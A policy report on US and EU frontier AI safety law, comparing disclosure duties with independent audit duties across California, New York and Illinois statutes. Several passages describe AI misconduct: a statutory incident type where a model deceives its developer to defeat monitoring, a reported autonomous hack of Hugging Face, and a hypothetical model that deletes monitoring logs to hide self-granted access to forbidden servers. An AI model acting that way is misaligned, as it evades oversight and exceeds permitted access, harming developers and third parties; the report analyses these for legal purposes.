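# Disclosure Duties and Verification Duties in Frontier AI Safety Law

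## What the two duties are and how they entered frontier AI law

Frontier AI safety law is the small body of statutes governing companies that build the most capable AI models. In the United States, these statutes have come from the states. California and New York enacted laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. The European Union has its own rules in the AI Act. These laws contain two kinds of duty. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information about its own safety practices or incidents. A verification duty requires someone independent of the developer to check its safety claims or practices. American legislators have found disclosure duties much easier to pass than verification duties.

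A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. Because capability is hard to write into a statute, California's law uses computing power instead and covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model and has annual revenue above $500 million is a large frontier developer and has the heaviest duties. It must publish a safety framework (the statute's term is "frontier AI framework"), which sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for California legislators that September, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents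 in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. An incident report is the notice a developer sends to the state after a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

### One safety claim under four kinds of law

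Suppose a developer says it tests every model before release to see whether it could help someone develop biological weapons. Without a law, the company can drop or break this promise without telling anyone.

A disclosure law makes the developer put the promise in a public framework and summarise the test results when it releases a model. It can also penalise false statements. Outsiders then know in more detail what the company says it does, and a state attorney general can sue over those statements. But nobody outside the company has examined the test records. If the developer released ten models last year and tested nine, the public will probably learn that the tenth was untested only if an employee reveals it.

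A compliance audit is an outside check on whether a developer follows its own framework or the statute. The auditor asks for the records of all ten models, compares the date of each test with the date of each release, and finds the gap. The auditor does not assess whether the test was any good, so five easy questions about pathogens would pass if the framework promised no more than that. An audit also can't find a violation if the commitment is worded so loosely that the developer can't break it. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), an article on the Illinois law, quotes one such commitment from a published framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company would meet even if it never consulted anyone.

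Unlike an audit, a safety assessment evaluates whether a model or a developer's practices are safe enough, regardless of what the developer has promised. The assessor might rerun the biological tests, write harder ones, and try to break the safeguards, then judge whether the model would give a novice real help. That judgement needs a standard, and experts have not agreed on one.

Under the other arrangements, a developer can release its model unless somebody stops it, but under a licensing system it must wait for an authority's approval. American pesticide law works roughly like this. The Environmental Protection Agency evaluates toxicity studies covering human exposure and long-term ecological effects, and it can grant conditional registrations or emergency exemptions where farmers need a product quickly. None of the state AI bills described below would have set up a licensing system.

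A disclosure duty alone produces only the firm's account of itself. A law can combine disclosure with verification by requiring an audit and requiring the developer to publish the auditor's findings. The result is checked disclosure, meaning published information that someone other than the firm has measured or confirmed.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law contained both duties. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually known as SB 1047, would have required developers to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted material and written a signed report listing any breaches and assessing the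 company's internal controls. The developer would then have had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could have demanded the full report.

The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its term for mass casualties and comparable disasters. The auditor would have had to check compliance with the whole section containing this ban and several duties to take reasonable care. It is hard to see how anyone could have done that without forming some view on whether the safeguards were adequate, so the compliance audit would have been partly a safety assessment.

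Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The message does not mention audits, so the veto is weak evidence that the bill failed because of verification.

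### "Trust but verify"

Newsom then convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to propose an approach. The group's June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended "trust but verify". The state should rely on developers' knowledge of their own technology and also make sure that others can independently validate their claims.

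The argument for verification rests on two weaknesses of disclosure. First, companies can misrepresent what they know. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy that later work put at 63 to 83 per cent, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Second, even an honest developer can disclose only what it has found out, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers alone can understand the risks of a technology this new. Outside evaluators add far more people with a wider range of backgrounds, and they have no commercial tie to the result.

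The historical cases are less persuasive than the reasoning. The working group picked industries in which concealment had ended badly, and it says it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Neither case had an outside check on the same firms at the same time, so the history can show that unchecked statements misled people but not how much an auditor would have changed. The group also predicts that verified disclosure would start a "race to the top", since a company that cut corners would stand out, but its report contains no measurement of this effect.

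Bommasani and colleagues also respond to the charge of "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but change nothing. They argue that public information lets journalists, researchers and governments apply pressure, especially if someone has planned how to use it. The report did not endorse a particular bill or specify who should do the verifying.

### How the audit clauses disappeared, and where one survived

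Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned the report into a new bill, SB 53. In a July 2025 statement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office presented the bill as building on "trust, but verify" and said it would codify voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a verification duty. It explained its reasoning in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for the 16 July hearing. Developers would undergo a yearly third-party audit, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The check was narrower than SB 1047's because the auditor would compare the company only with its own protocol. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then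 have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Legislators removed the clause by September, less than two months after it was added, "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Other cuts in the same period also reduced what outsiders could learn. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The July draft would have required companies to publish risk assessments of models they use internally on their websites, but the amended bill replaced these with confidential summaries for a state office. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a September news article, judged the remaining bill more "trust" than "verify" and pointed out that catching a company in breach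 of its own policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

By contrast, GovAI's *Trust but Verify*, which the Carnegie Endowment first published in November 2026, counts SB 53 as an example of an approach in which companies design and disclose their practices and government bodies verify the claims. The two readings differ on what verification means. A state office that receives incident reports and can investigate has the power to check a claim, but this report uses "verification duty" to mean a requirement that the check happen whether or not anyone already suspects a problem.

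New York also moved from verification to disclosure, though by a different route. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, was introduced in March 2025. It required a yearly independent audit and a published report, and it did not delay the audits to give auditors time to establish themselves. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which both houses passed in June, had no audit clause but still forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The audit had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. AI companies kept pressing for a law closer to California's, and Governor Kathy Hochul moved towards that model in December, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes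 to AI bill* (2025) reported. She signed the act that month on the understanding that it would be amended, and the amendments later replaced the June text with transparency requirements. In May 2026 the act's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, introduced a separate bill to restore third-party verification, and the New York State Senate (2026) sent it to committee.

Illinois kept its audit clause in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require yearly audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks. New York's bill texts show that a similar clause was removed before either house's final vote, although NYU Stern describes the state as having passed the requirement before dropping it.

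Three trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) opposed the Illinois bill because, they said, there were no certified auditors, audit methods or settled safety standards. This objection has some force against a safety assessment, which requires a standard, but less against checking whether a company's records match its own promises. Few firms will probably offer such checks until companies have to buy them. California's bill had set a 2030 start date for similar reasons, but the clause still failed. The Illinois bill had the endorsement of Anthropic and OpenAI, which may have mattered more than how it was drafted.

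### Telling changed behaviour from changed paperwork

Whether these duties make AI development safer depends on what companies do differently. A developer changes its behaviour if it delays or withholds a release, adds a safeguard, tests more models or tests them harder, corrects a wrong claim, or reports an incident sooner than it otherwise would have. Writing a new framework with the statute's headings, or renaming an existing document, changes only the paperwork. SB 53 lets a developer meet its transparency-report duty with the system card, the technical summary that companies were already publishing alongside new models.

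The developer that tested nine models out of ten could change its behaviour by testing the tenth. It could instead edit its framework to read "we aim to test every model", and a compliance audit would then find nothing wrong even though only the paperwork had changed. An audit duty can therefore push a company towards vaguer promises as well as towards keeping the ones it has made. Transformer notes that published policies could still help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, but that effect is only potential until someone sues.

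Comparing dates is not enough to show whether a law caused a change. In May 2025, four months before SB 53 was signed, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A researcher who compared 2024 with 2026 might credit the statute for those safeguards, although the company's own framework and a more capable model explain them better. Other rules were also being introduced at the time. Before SB 53 passed, most frontier developers had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also calls for safety frameworks.

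A before-and-after comparison can also understate a law's effect, because a company that expects a bill to pass may adjust while legislators are still debating it. Part of the effect then falls in the "before" period. Incident counts can mislead because a reporting duty will raise the number of known incidents even if the actual number stays the same or falls.

The usual remedy is to compare these companies with similar ones that the law does not reach. Frontier AI has few candidates, because only a handful of companies build these models and they sell much the same product in every state, so a change made to comply with California law also reaches users in Texas. California's $500 million revenue threshold separates firms, but those above it differ from those below it in staff, money and ambition. Release dates in different countries look more promising, since one company may launch the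 same model under different rules. GovAI lists a June 2026 study by John Lidiard and colleagues of models that reached the European Union and the United Kingdom late or never. The cause of a late or missing release still needs separate proof, because the AI Act does not bind the United Kingdom, and a company short of computing capacity might serve its home market first.

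## What the disclosure laws of California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the New York act on 19 December 2025 and signed the amendments she had negotiated on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act repeats long passages of the California statute word for word, so most duties are the same in both states. New York, however, has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a regulator that can write rules.

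### Who has to comply

The 10^26 threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also applies to anyone who has only begun a training run intended to exceed it. Later fine-tuning is added to the original run's total, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

A developer above that threshold but with revenue of $500 million or less must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a small laboratory with a rich parent company counts as large.

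Outsiders may not be able to tell which developers are above the computing threshold, because the records belong to the developers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The statement names the company, its main owners and the people who will answer official questions, and the developer must renew it every two years. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed and charges them for its running costs. A company that fails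 to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research.

### What goes into a framework

Both statutes list ten topics that a framework must address. The company must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply once a model crosses them, and how the company reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and responds to incidents. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The remaining topics are outside standards, internal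 governance and updates to the framework.

Neither statute sets a threshold, names a test or requires a particular safeguard. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York's wording is a little stricter, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. But a company could probably satisfy either statute by writing that it decides case by case whether to use outside assessors.

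The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

### Reports at release and summaries of internal risk

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report resembles a product page, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the other steps it took under its framework, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it doesn't have to involve any.

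Developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, because both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers must instead send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies the alternative schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. Because the wording covers assessments that exist, a company that assessed nothing in a given quarter might have nothing to send, although it could then be breaking its own framework.

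Developers may redact parts of their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could read that text later, but nobody has to check the redactions when developers make them.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

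SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events, and the RAISE Act uses the same definition:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if someone dies or is physically hurt as a result.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer's losing control of a frontier model, if this kills or injures someone.
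4. A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

These tests leave out many incidents. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though it could never get the weights back. An agent that escaped its developer's control and destroyed $50 million of another company's data would not meet the third test, because it injured nobody, or the second, because catastrophic property damage starts above $1 billion. Real events can fall close to these limits, as did OpenAI models' hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls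 "inadvertent and autonomous."

A similar threshold applies to misuse by people. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed ten people, the deaths would fall short of the "more than 50" in the definition of catastrophic risk. A court might read "materialization" more loosely, but there is little basis for that in the text. The fourth category covers deception of the developer, so a model that deceived its users or an outside tester would not qualify under it.

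Neither law requires developers to report near misses. If a developer found that its filter for weapons questions had been off for a week, it would not have to report the failure as long as nobody had happened to exploit it. Yet regulators might learn more about the company's practices from such a failure than from an attack that no reasonable safeguard could have stopped.

### One incident under both laws

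At a hypothetical large frontier developer, engineers in San Francisco and New York write code with an unreleased model. On Monday 1 March 2027, one of them notices that the model has been deleting entries from the logs that the company's monitoring software reads. By Thursday the safety team has learned that the model did this to hide that it had given itself access to servers that were off limits. Nobody had set this up as a test. The team decides that the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident.

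The company makes that decision alone. If the team had judged the extra risk to be slight, the company would have had no duty to report, and no outsider would have seen the logs.

In California, the company must tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of "discovering" the incident. The deadline is 19 March counting from Thursday, but it would be 16 March if a court held that the company had discovered the incident on Monday.

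New York's deadline is shorter and harder to delay. Under the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the section of the state code with the incident rules, the company has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The company must therefore report to the office in the Department of Financial Services by Sunday 7 March. If the deleted logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the deadline could have passed on Thursday. New York's law applies because engineers in the state use the model. If the company had built and used it only in San Francisco, the law probably would not have applied.

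Suppose the team finds on Friday that the model has also got into a hospital's network and could shut down equipment that patients depend on. Both states then give the company 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. California's SB 53 contains this 24-hour rule too, although people sometimes describe it as New York's.

For an ordinary incident report, both states' forms must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. The company may send corrections later. Neither statute requires the company to hand over logs or explain how it fixed the problem, though New York's office could add requirements for information after an incident. Officials in both states must review developers' reports, but the statutes don't specify what a review involves.

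Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Each state instead issues an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, from which a reader might learn that developers had reported four incidents, but not which developers. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, so the invented incident would probably appear in the one due a year later. New York's first is due on 1 January 2028.

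California's stated reason for keeping the reports secret is that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is persuasive while a weakness is still open, but much less so a year after the company has fixed it. New York's exemption cites section 1421 for the summaries of internal risk, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and someone filing a records request may try to use it.

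### Whistleblower channels

Employees who report problems matter more when nobody outside the company inspects its records. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or is breaking the act. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the act does not list journalists.

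A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In deciding who is protected, the statute uses a wider definition of an incident, which includes theft of model weights that results in property damage and covers models below the computing threshold. This wider definition does not expand what the company must report. An engineer on a product team who saw an untested model released would probably not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law might still protect them.

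California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up probably contributed to it, the company has the heavy burden of proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

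### How a company's own promise becomes binding

Before these laws, a safety framework was voluntary. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and makes failure to comply with it a violation. New York's law uses the same words. A developer that promised in its framework to test all ten of its models for biological misuse but tested only nine would now be breaking the law.

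A large frontier developer that broke its framework and announced that it had followed it would probably break a second rule. Large frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and no frontier developer may make such a statement about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Neither law has that defence for breaking the framework itself, so a developer could still be fined for an honest mistake.

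In California the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the New York State Senate's text creates no right for private citizens to sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The statutes leave open whether a court should treat a repeated failure as one violation or many, which could greatly change the total penalty. The penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would be in breach but would not face a fine under either act.

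To enforce these laws, the Attorney General also has to learn that a developer has violated them. Akerman, a law firm, wrote in a client alert that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework. Illinois has since tried to fill this gap with audits. A complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has already accused the company of departing from its framework, but such complaints depend on what outsiders can infer from published documents.

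A developer can also avoid a violation by promising less in its framework, just as it could to satisfy an auditor. It has to publish the looser wording and give a reason, but nobody has to approve the reason. It has up to 30 days after a material change to publish, so it could weaken its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new text weeks later. It is unclear whether leaving the old version online in the meantime would violate the ban on misleading statements.

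The penalties therefore give companies a reason to write vague frameworks rather than precise ones. Publicity gives them a reason to keep precise commitments, since anyone can compare two versions of a document and ask why a commitment has gone. New York's office can write regulations to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it could spell out what "in detail" means. But the act still mainly requires companies to describe what they have chosen to do, and it omits the ban on unreasonably risky releases that was in the June 2025 text.

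### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, so a developer could argue that a mandatory framework or risk summary forces it to publish opinions about its own products.

The outcome of a First Amendment challenge would depend heavily on which of three tests the court applied. Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that regulate speech by its content, requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising. It lets a state require a company to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its own services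 if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

The closest AI case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it. Judge Bernal refused to suspend the law but reviewed it more strictly than courts have traditionally reviewed regulatory disclosures, according to a Lawfare commentary. He also said that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

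On appeal, much of the argument is about whether these summaries are commercial speech at all. xAI contends that they are not. *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a July brief on the other side, replies that commercial speech is broader than an offer to sell something, that the training-data summaries fall within it, and that the *Zauderer* test should apply. California defends the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

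Nine days before that hearing, the same court found that California's climate-disclosure laws were likely unconstitutional in requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risk and indirect emissions (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). The state may still require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The ruling blocks the other requirements only while the litigation continues.

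If courts carried that division over to AI, some parts of SB 53 would be easier to defend than others. A model's release date and whether outsiders tested it are facts about the company's own conduct, much like its direct emissions. A published assessment of whether a model could contribute to mass casualties looks more like a climate-risk report, because it is a forecast about a contested subject. The framework falls between the two because it discusses speculative dangers, but the company chooses what to say and mainly describes its own procedures. Incident reports are probably easier to defend, since they go to a state office in confidence and concern past events.

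Neither case is about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so this remains a guess. Both statutes are severable, so a court could strike down one duty and leave the others in place.

### The attempts to pre-empt state law

The other threat is federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. AI companies operating nationally would rather follow one set of rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested each federal move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the group argues no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws. The argument is strong against an executive order on its own, because an order cannot create the power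 to override a state statute. But it does not protect state laws from an act of Congress, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

One of the two main proposals in Congress is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June 2026. The draft would pre-empt state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It would replace them with federal duties, including transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a role for independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

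During those three years, states could not add stricter rules where the pre-emption clause applied. LawAI, a research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written. It recommended narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

In July Obernolte introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. According to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

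Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken oversight. Both proposals provide for outside checks, which California and New York do not require, so a developer could lose its state disclosure duties but gain a federal verification duty. The danger for supporters of the state laws is that a federal statute pre-empts those laws but gives its own auditors too little power, or that Congress removes the audits before passing it, as lawmakers did in California and New York.

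Each state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that opts for the federal rule violates state law if it breaks that rule, and in New York it must still send the office a copy of each report.

Congress has not passed either proposal. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

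## What the new audit laws and pledges require

Illinois is the only American state whose law requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September 2026 and Virginia ordered a study, but neither state requires developers to be audited. A bill in Congress would go further than Illinois by having government-licensed assessors judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough.

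### The Illinois audit, step by step

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It mostly follows the California and New York laws, with the same revenue threshold and ten framework topics, and New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the audit clause and the duties to publish a framework and transparency reports.

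The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. The Illinois duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the public might not see a first report until 2029. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client memorandum from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. That would let a company find and fix problems without publishing them.

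The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. The fee must not depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. This clearly stops an auditor from owning the developer's shares. But because the act doesn't define "financial interest", it might not stop a firm from earning ten times its audit fee by advising the same developer on security. The act also doesn't limit how many years a firm can audit the same developer, and a developer can replace an auditor after an unfavourable report.

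The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had brought in a few safety researchers for earlier projects could probably qualify. The state does not license or approve auditors. They must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from accountancy, where professional bodies have spent decades writing such standards. Auditors of safety frameworks have far fewer established standards to follow. The act does not specify how much evidence they need before they can report that a developer has complied.

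An auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect genuine secrets but leave most of the evidence with the developer, which could make disputed findings harder to defend. The clause doesn't mention interviewing staff or using the models. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, though checking whether a developer ran a test may require only the records.

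Under the statute, the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means section 10, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act. Incident reporting is in section 15 and whistleblower protection in section 20, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every critical safety incident to the state. The framework reduces this gap a little, because it must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether staff followed that description.

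At the end of the audit, the auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". If the auditor finds material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and recommend ways to improve the company's compliance processes. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the kinds of information they reviewed. A reader could tell whether the audit was based on test logs or policy documents, unless the developer had redacted the kinds of information reviewed.

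The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, under much the same rules as in California and New York. Unlike the audit clause in SB 1047, this one entitles officials only to a redacted version, even if they ask for the report. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports that officials hold from public-records requests, so it evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation or a lawsuit.

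The act doesn't require a developer that receives an unfavorable audit report to follow the recommendations, withdraw a model or delay the next one, and it doesn't require the auditor to alert the state. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or fails to have an audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

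The report's main legal value is as evidence, which officials in California and New York have no regular way of getting. A company will probably use one framework for all three states, so a violation that an Illinois auditor documents could lead to lawsuits in the other two.

### How a developer could pass with a weak framework

Another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. The auditor, however, examines the developer's conduct and could complete the audit without running a model. Section 10 does not require the auditor to assess whether the developer's framework would keep catastrophic risk low. NYU Stern likewise interprets the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

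Suppose Company A's framework has one threshold for biological weapons, a score of 95 per cent on a 40-question multiple-choice test written by its own staff. If a model crosses the threshold, a committee "will consider whether further mitigations are appropriate". The company consults outside experts "where useful". In 2028 it releases three models, which answer 28, 34 and 39 of the questions correctly. The last score is 97.5 per cent, so the committee meets for 20 minutes, decides that the existing filter is enough and approves the release.

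The auditor confirms that the framework covers all ten topics. It compares the test and release dates and finds that each test came before the release. The committee's minutes show that it considered further mitigations, as promised, and the transparency report includes the score. The company consulted no outside experts, but it had promised to do so only where useful. The auditor reports that Company A has substantially complied, although nobody has found out whether the third model could help a novice make a pathogen.

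Company B promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before every release. It keeps the promise for two models, then cuts testing of the third to three weeks to meet a launch date. Its auditor would probably have to report a material deviation, and the Attorney General could seek a fine. Company B gets a worse report than Company A even though it has tested its models far more thoroughly. A customer or journalist who compared only their audit results would draw the wrong conclusion.

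The auditor has one way to examine the substance of a safety claim. Section 10 repeats California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit also covers compliance with that ban. If Company A announced that its third model posed no meaningful biological risk when its own scientists had written a memo to the contrary, the auditor ought to report it. Company A might invoke the good-faith defence and argue that it believed its test. The auditor would then have to decide whether relying on 40 multiple-choice questions was reasonable, which is close to a safety assessment but limited to what the company chose to say in public.

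### California's rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws regulate auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. However, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements".

SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government recognises as competent to assess AI systems or developers. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. It must consider an applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending an IVO and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from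 competing AI companies. An IVO may charge a developer market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods. Once designated, an IVO sends the state a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its governance or funding. The law doesn't require that report to include findings about any developer.

The act expressly does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers would have some legal reason to volunteer, because an audit that followed one of the standards identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

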